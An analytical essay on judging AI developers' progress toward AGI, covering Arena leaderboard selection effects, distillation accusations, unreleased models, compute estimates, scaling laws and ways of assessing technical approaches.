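Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A formula then turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one 11 points ahead should win about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that developers could test several unnamed versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. Meta then published one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper.

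Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores will usually be too high. If luck follows a bell curve, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 27 about two.

To test this in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

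LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also noted, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. However, a developer who can publish the higher of two uncertain scores still benefits from the uncertainty.

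Neither side is neutral, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena is probably right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version voters like best out of 27. LMArena thinks this is good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is a problem for judging how close a project is to AGI, because a model can please voters without being more capable.

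For example, Meta entered Arena's leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that Meta had released for download. In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this answer because developers could still test dozens of models and quietly drop those that scored poorly.

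Developers can still test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best score. Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing is marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, which helps correct scores that were high by luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and suggested a limit of three at a time, but the rules require neither.

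### Capability borrowed from a leader

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many requests, saving the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. If the developer can also obtain the reasoning that the rival's model writes out, its own model can learn how to work through the problems. Many developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

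A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can do what its test scores indicate, but the scores don't show whether the project could have reached that level alone. The leader had to discover a training method that produces good answers, and a follower can copy those answers without discovering one. Two followers could therefore have identical records even if only one has good methods of its own. If the leader stopped improving or cut off access, that follower would carry on and might take the lead, while the one that relied on copying would slow down.

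In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). On 8 September, US agencies accused those three, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of copying, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024 and had significantly shortened development times.

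Anthropic made a more detailed accusation later that month, described in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic said that Moonshot had collected 23 million exchanges between May and July and trained on Claude's reasoning. It also said that Moonshot had passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. If so, even people who used Moonshot's chatbot every day may have been judging Anthropic's model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot too, on 30 September.

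Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. It declined to comment on the US agencies' accusations, which China's commerce ministry called groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some outside researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3, and that some of them credited the company's own technical innovations.

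The accusers' published counts of accounts and exchanges are evidence that somebody collected a lot of answers, but they don't show how much a particular model gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI sector as a whole. More exchanges may not mean a larger gain. Of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Yet DeepSeek, unlike MiniMax, is among the eight highest-scoring developers in Epoch AI's September data.

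There is no way to correct a score for distillation, but seeing what happens to followers who lose access would be informative. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data taken from Claude by 90% to 99%. If the Chinese developers then fell further behind, that would suggest they had depended on that data, but they may have moved to another source. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra, and notes that no public technical evidence confirms the claims.

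A result that no leading model had achieved before would be stronger evidence of independence, as would a training method that works when others try it without a leading model's outputs.

### Models that the public can't test

An *unreleased model* is one that a developer has trained, and may use internally, but has not offered to the public. Every new model is unreleased at first, so public results tend to make a project look weaker than it is.

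The gap between released and internal models may widen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next one, so the leading company gains the most from using its model internally. Keeping the model private also hides its abilities from competitors and, one might add, prevents them from distilling it.

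Nobody has measured the usual delay between internal use and release, but two cases from 2026 give some idea. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version in March, at least ten weeks before Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic the public lead. So Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in late May, when its released models still trailed OpenAI's by months.

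The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. The next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. So for at least seven weeks, OpenAI had a newer model than its public record showed. At the frontier's usual pace, models gain almost two ECI points in seven weeks, which was OpenAI's entire lead over Anthropic in September.

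These delays affect the ranking when they differ between projects. If one project releases its models after two weeks and another after twelve, the comparison will favor the first by ten weeks. A project that spends longer on safety tests can look less capable for that reason alone. Restricted access has a similar effect on Arena, which lists only models that are generally available.

Outside testers can correct for this if developers give them access before release. Stix and colleagues also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do, which would let officials compare projects more accurately than the public can. Such arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that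 OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information.

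## What a project's resources say about its future speed

Even a complete performance record, including every internal model, would show only where a project stands today. Forecasting who will reach AGI first also requires knowing how fast each project is improving. A follower five ECI points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year will never catch up if it also gains 14, but will catch up in 15 months if it gains 18.

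A project's past speed is an uncertain guide to its future speed, since a project can slow down, as Google did after February 2026. Its resources might help predict such changes earlier, because a project has to buy chips and hire researchers before it can use them to produce a better model.

### How resources turn into progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple model of AI development. Researchers, computers and existing AI models produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, along with data and computing power for training, produce a more capable AI model. A project therefore needs computing power, or *compute*, to test ideas, to run the AI models that help its researchers and to train the next model.

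Money buys most of these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of a project's research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by how much it spends on each. Suppose a project spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on compute. If its staff grows 2.5-fold in a year and its compute 3.3-fold, its research effort roughly triples. Both growth rates are close to the industry's recent ones, so a project that only doubles its research effort in a year is probably growing more slowly than its competitors.

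This average works only if a project can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Nobody knows how far chips can replace researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive. If a team has run out of good training data, or is waiting for chips to run its experiments on, hiring more people won't help much. Managers are responsible for avoiding such shortages, but outsiders can hardly measure how good a project's management is. They can't easily measure its data either, and published headcounts mix researchers with other staff, so compute is the resource they can estimate best.

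### How outsiders estimate computing power

Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore converts each fleet into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The evidence about computing resources differs by company. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computers can draw. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described its data centers in a stock-market filing. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent company owns and what share its AI lab can use. The share is partly guesswork because both companies also use chips to choose advertisements, and Google rents many to outside customers.

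For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put that capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because the figure comes from a rival, Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 992 to 1,889 megawatts, with a middle value of 1,377.

Next comes the amount of compute per megawatt. Epoch AI thinks that about 52% of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 762 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The Nvidia and Google chips that made up the rest provide about 977. The average is 0.52 × 762 + 0.48 × 977, or about 865, and the fleet is therefore:

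1,377 megawatts × 865 per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

The power figure could be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and the average per megawatt by a factor of nearly 1.2. Both are unlikely to be far off in the same direction, so the 90% range for the result, 842,000 to 1.72 million, is only slightly wider than the range for power alone.

One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then, which is consistent with a total above a million. Anthropic's spending fits less well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips, or added most of them late in the year.

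Analysts sometimes infer a data center's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). When they know the number and type of chips, they can make a more reliable estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. About 80% of the time, Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

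To estimate the compute behind one particular model, outsiders use a different formula:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If a developer ran 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would use about 6.2 × 10^26 operations. An outsider who knew only that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, at a utilisation of 30% to 50%, would get a range of 3.1 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27. Outsiders often face this problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

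### Which developers have the most

The table shows Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five American developers it covers, in H100-equivalents. The estimates include chips that serve customers as well as those used for research.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
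| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 3.1-fold |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank. Anthropic seems to have grown fastest, but Epoch AI based its 2024 figure for Anthropic on spending and its 2025 figure on power. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, Epoch AI's spending method gave a figure about a third higher than its power method, so part of the difference in growth rates could come from the change in method.

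OpenAI's advantage in research compute is also smaller than its advantage in total compute, because serving customers uses chips as well as earning money to buy them. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.

Budgets are harder to compare than chip fleets. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in a category that is mostly AI research. Google may still have had more research compute, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI thinks Google's cost per unit of compute could be less than half of OpenAI's.

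These figures are also nearly a year old, and all five companies have kept building. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

### Do more resources produce better models?

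If compute determined capability, we could predict the developers' ranking from the table. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the effect of training compute, which uses Epoch AI's work, implies that each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points. If every developer put the same share of its fleet into training, the fleets at the end of 2025 would produce the gaps in the middle column below, which can be compared with the actual gaps between the developers' best released models in September 2026.

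| Developer | Expected gap to OpenAI | Actual gap to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.6 points behind | 4.6 points behind |
| Anthropic | 2.5 points behind | 0.8 points ahead |
| Meta | 3.6 points behind | 6.5 points behind |
| xAI | 6.6 points behind | 5.5 points behind |

Of the five developers, the three with the largest fleets also score highest, so compute is some guide. But three of the four predictions are off by about three or four points, or two to three months of progress at the frontier. These errors are several times larger than the actual gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

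The prediction works best for xAI, although people often cite xAI as proof that resources don't produce results. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, while xAI's models scored well below the leaders'. But OpenAI and Google spread their chips over many sites, and xAI had the least total compute of the five. SpaceX also rents some of that compute to xAI's competitors. By November, Epoch AI put an Amazon site used by Anthropic ahead of Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts to 946, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

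GPT-5 is a better objection. Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Epoch AI attributes this to new techniques in post-training, the stage in which developers improve the answers and reasoning of a model they have already trained on huge amounts of text (pre-training). With these techniques, developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied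 the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare under pressure from competitors.

OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of the company's research compute in 2024. A smaller final run therefore doesn't mean that a project needed fewer resources to develop its model.

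DeepSeek is the best-known case of good results on a small budget. Its best model tied with Meta's in Epoch AI's September data. Epoch AI has not published an estimate of how much compute DeepSeek has, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts all Chinese companies' combined share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%. DeepSeek therefore probably matched Meta with far less compute. It may have had better methods, or it may have trained on the outputs of other companies' models (distillation), as Anthropic and the US government allege.

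Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found little sign that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. They compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for release date, they estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, used it about 60 times as efficiently as small developers.

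Over longer periods, compute predicts performance much better. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. The compute used for the best model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

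The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates growth at the frontier. It starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 already existed. It ends with GPT-4.5, so it leaves out GPT-5, which came soon after and performed better with less training compute.

Even so, the study helps explain why compute can predict progress over years but be a poor way to rank current rivals. Mertens and colleagues found that one model can use compute 41 times as efficiently as another from the same company. Growth in compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands outweighs that difference. But at the end of 2025, the largest of the five fleets was less than three times the size of the smallest, so differences in method could easily reverse the order. A project with only a tenth of the leader's training compute, however, would be about 15 ECI points, or a year of progress, behind unless better methods or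 copying made up the difference.

### When AI does part of the research

AI models now do some of the work of improving AI, so a project's current capability may affect its future speed. Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of this work with an index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5.

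Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, that outsiders can't check. The figures also measure the share of work that AI does, and a large share may produce only a small gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the people who check Claude's code have already become the bottleneck. In its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

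OpenAI made a similar claim in September, in its post *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

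Independent evidence is scarcer and less impressive. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

Some people expect better AI to produce still better AI, ever faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration *self-sustaining* if it continues even when a project stops adding people and chips. They calculate that this requires each extra ECI point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 ECI points. At 15% per point, that makes research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to produce another 1% improvement in algorithms. Below 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the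 last and the process fades.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. Those reports are shaky, and two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They think the effect has been growing and can't rule out a rapid acceleration. But an acceleration wouldn't necessarily bring AGI closer at the same pace, because AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other things.

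Even feedback that isn't self-sustaining can widen a lead. At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If each project could use only its own models, a small advantage in staff or chips would eventually become about two and a half times as large.

But developers sell their models, so a follower's researchers can use the leader's latest one as soon as it is public. They go without it only in the weeks before its release, though those weeks may be valuable. In a chart that Willison reproduced from OpenAI's report, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from about $150 in July to $600 in late August. His best guess is that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

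Followers also need chips to benefit, because AI agents run on chips and the experiments they propose require more. If agents take over more of the research, compute will matter more and staff numbers less, which should help Google catch up more than it helps DeepSeek.

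## Judging whether a technical approach can reach AGI

Chips and researchers bring a project closer to AGI only if its *technical approach*, meaning its design and training methods, can produce AGI. The leading developers share the approach of training a large neural network to predict text, then improving it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. If this approach can't produce AGI, all the leaders will fall short, and a project that looks hopeless today may be the closest.

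Nobody has a reliable way to judge an approach before it succeeds, but several methods give part of the answer.

### What scaling laws can predict

A language model in training gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute. A common form of this *scaling law* is:

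loss = E + k × C^−b

C is the compute used for training. E is the loss that remains however much compute a developer adds, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate E, k and b from small training runs, then use the curve to predict the loss of a large run.

Suppose E is 1.7, k is 1 and b is 0.15, close to the exponent implied by a fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022.

| Compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
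|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.41 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above E, the irreducible loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. Predictions of loss from compute can be very accurate. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

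Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a calculation right. If the probability the model gives those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, the model has learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002.

The ability to complete long tasks can seem to appear suddenly, even when accuracy on each step improves smoothly. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 0.5% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds 61% of the time. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but GPT-4 also reversed a trend in which larger models had been getting worse at judging bets by their odds instead of their results.

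Scaling laws of this kind also cover only pre-training. Someone who judged OpenAI's models by pre-training compute alone would probably have expected GPT-4.5 to beat GPT-5. A curve fitted to one design also doesn't show whether another design would do better.

### Listing the abilities that are missing

A more direct method is to list what an AGI must be able to do and check what is missing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results, and gave each a weight of 10%. An evaluator gives the AI tasks adapted from human tests and adds up its points, with a score of 100% meaning AGI.

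| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
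| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and their scores didn't improve at all between the two models. A straight line through those scores never reaches 10. This makes it unreliable to extend the total in a straight line, which would add the missing 43 points by early 2029 because the total rose 30 points in 29 months.

Long-term memory storage is the most interesting gap because it may be a limit of the approach. A language model's network stops learning when training ends, though the model can still keep notes or a long record of the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long records will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A developer could reply that if notes work, it hardly matters whether they resemble human memory. Performance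 on tasks lasting several weeks should eventually settle this, but METR's current tasks are too short.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's breadth, since a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable abilities. But the definition doesn't make clear whether an AI must act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

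These scores no longer show what the best models can do, because GPT-5 is now more than a year old and GPT-6 Astra is 17 ECI points ahead of it. They were also never meant to show which ability will make the others possible.

### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to find those abilities, which they call canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Researchers first ask experts about the limits of current AI and turn each limit into a milestone. The experts then draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only path to something important.

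They recommend asking machine learning researchers what goes wrong with the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human capacities machines lack. They advise against simply asking machine learning researchers for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that is outside the researchers' expertise.

For their trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines and found three candidates. The first was the ability to represent a scene or sentence as separate parts that can be recombined, which they thought would underpin grammar, mathematics and flexible memory. The second was flexible memory itself, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The third was reasoning about things that aren't visible, such as intentions. They drew the map of arrows without the experts and described it as far from definitive.

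Five years later, the map looks half right. Continual learning is still missing, and so is the memory it was supposed to depend on. But GPT-5 gets full marks for grammar and mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, although nobody had announced that a model had mastered recombinable parts, which was supposed to come first. Either language models acquired that ability without anyone noticing, or they didn't need it. A canary is useful only if researchers can test for it separately, before the abilities that depend on it appear.

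Researchers now tend to name milestones that are easier to observe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what evidence would change their minds about the automation of their own work. Coding came up eight times and gains in researchers' productivity three times. One participant wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, far more than Anthropic has reported. Such milestones are good evidence of progress, but they give less warning than a canary would, because automation is already well under way by the time AI reaches one.

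### Technology readiness levels

NASA engineers judge new technology on a scale of nine *technology readiness levels*. At level 1, researchers understand the basic principles, and at level 9 the system works in real use. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the scale to AI in *AI Watch*, a European Commission report. They improved it by rating each technology several times, at different degrees of generality. They assigned the levels from the scientific and commercial literature and had a panel of specialists check them.

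Machine translation shows why generality matters. Rough automatic translation was at level 9 in 2022, since anyone could use Google's. High-quality translation in restricted domains was at levels 1 to 3. High-quality translation of any text, including novels and jokes, was at level 1, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called it a utopia in the short or medium term. For large models that handle both text and images, they rated ordinary language tasks high but reasoning and common sense at levels 1 to 3.

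This was a sensible description of 2022 but too pessimistic about the next few years. By September 2024, OpenAI was selling a model that reasons at length. In most engineering, each component moves up the scale separately, and the last few levels are slow because somebody has to build a factory or pass a safety inspection. But a single language model can improve at translation, reasoning and programming at once, and millions of people can use it the same day.

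Unlike a list of products, the charts show whether a technology's readiness drops sharply when it has to become more general. If it does, the hard part is probably still ahead, as with self-driving cars that work only in certain cities. The readiness levels don't indicate how long the hard part will take, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet predict AI's capabilities even in the short term.

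### When only engineering remains

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how to tell when the scientific problems were solved and only money was needed to finish the work. They call this stage the *runway*. In 1932, no amount of money could have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists didn't know which problems to work on. By 1942 they did, and the Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three and a half years. At its peak, the project cost about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of GDP in 2020 would have been roughly $80 billion a year.

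The difference is what they call *surface area*, meaning how many parts of a problem people can work on at once. Levin and Maas suggest six signs that it has grown large enough:

- Researchers can divide AGI into sub-problems that would add up to it.
- They can calculate how much progress a given amount of data or compute will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare scientific talent.
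- Several routes around each obstacle are available at the same time.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed companies and governments start to behave as if AGI were within reach.

"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) argued that AI research had probably not yet reached the "runway", the stage when the path to AGI is clear enough that a huge investment could greatly speed up progress. But it took seriously the possibility that making language models larger would be enough to reach AGI. Part of its evidence was that no AI lab had annual funding in the billions, while five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. It argued that those companies would be investing far more if any lab could make a convincing case that AGI was close.

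By that standard, the evidence has reversed. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Experiments in mathematics and programming are also quick because a computer can check the answers. Developers have scaling laws for loss, but they lack an agreed list of sub-problems. People disagree, for example, about whether long-term memory is an engineering task or needs a discovery.

The money is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI earns revenue from models that fall short of AGI, so an investor can support it without believing that AGI is near. Funders can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on the mistaken assumption that machine intelligence was ready to be engineered.

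### What surveys of researchers can settle

The most quoted evidence against the current approach comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In its survey of researchers, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to van der Weij, a researcher who summarised the results on LessWrong.

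The survey question covered all current approaches, but The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described it as a question about adding computing power and data. A researcher who expects language models to reach AGI with better training methods could answer "very unlikely", because that would take more than scaling up. So could a researcher who thinks the whole field is on the wrong track. The 76% could therefore include people who disagree about whether language models can reach AGI.

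More than 60% of the respondents thought human-like reasoning would require a substantial contribution from symbolic methods, according to The Decoder. These methods manipulate explicit facts and rules, as an algebra program does.

Earlier surveys suggest that such opinions can change quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares researchers' 2016 forecasts for 18 milestones with those from a 2019 survey. The 2019 survey gave earlier dates for 13 of the milestones. The expected date for AI to do well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, became 29 years earlier. Cremer and Whittlestone add that such surveys don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

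### Paying experts to inspect the plan

All of these methods rely on what developers choose to make public. An agency with money and technical staff could instead ask each project to explain how it intends to succeed, and then check the explanation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is doing this for quantum computers. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is meant to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost.

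| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine and a plausible path to it | $1 million |
| B | Produce a research plan, list its risks and propose prototypes to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Work with government experts who check that the machine can be built and will work | $300 million |

More than 20 organisations have taken part in DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative since 2024. Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) reported on the promotions to stage B last November. By 8 October 2026, seven companies were in stage B and six were in stage C, including IBM, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Google was still in stage A, but DARPA's *Stage B Selection* explains that it had joined later than most. Companies also disappear from the list between contracts, so a company's absence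 doesn't mean the reviewers rejected it.

In its review, DARPA judges each design on its own merits and could approve all of them or none. In March it invited new entrants, especially those with distinct approaches, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026).

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed, because the obstacles differ from one design to another. If each of the six companies in stage C had only an 11% chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.89^6, or just over 50%. This reasoning applies less to leading AI developers because they all rely on similar models. If a flaw in the approach prevents one of them from reaching AGI, the others probably can't reach it either.

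A similar review of AGI projects would be harder to run. Quantum companies can specify a machine and calculate what it should do, but nobody can calculate which abilities the next language model will have. An award of $300 million would also mean little to OpenAI, which spends many times that on research, so the government would need another way to persuade developers to reveal their plans. Even a partial review, though, could distinguish developers that have a plan for, say, continual learning from those that only hope it will emerge.

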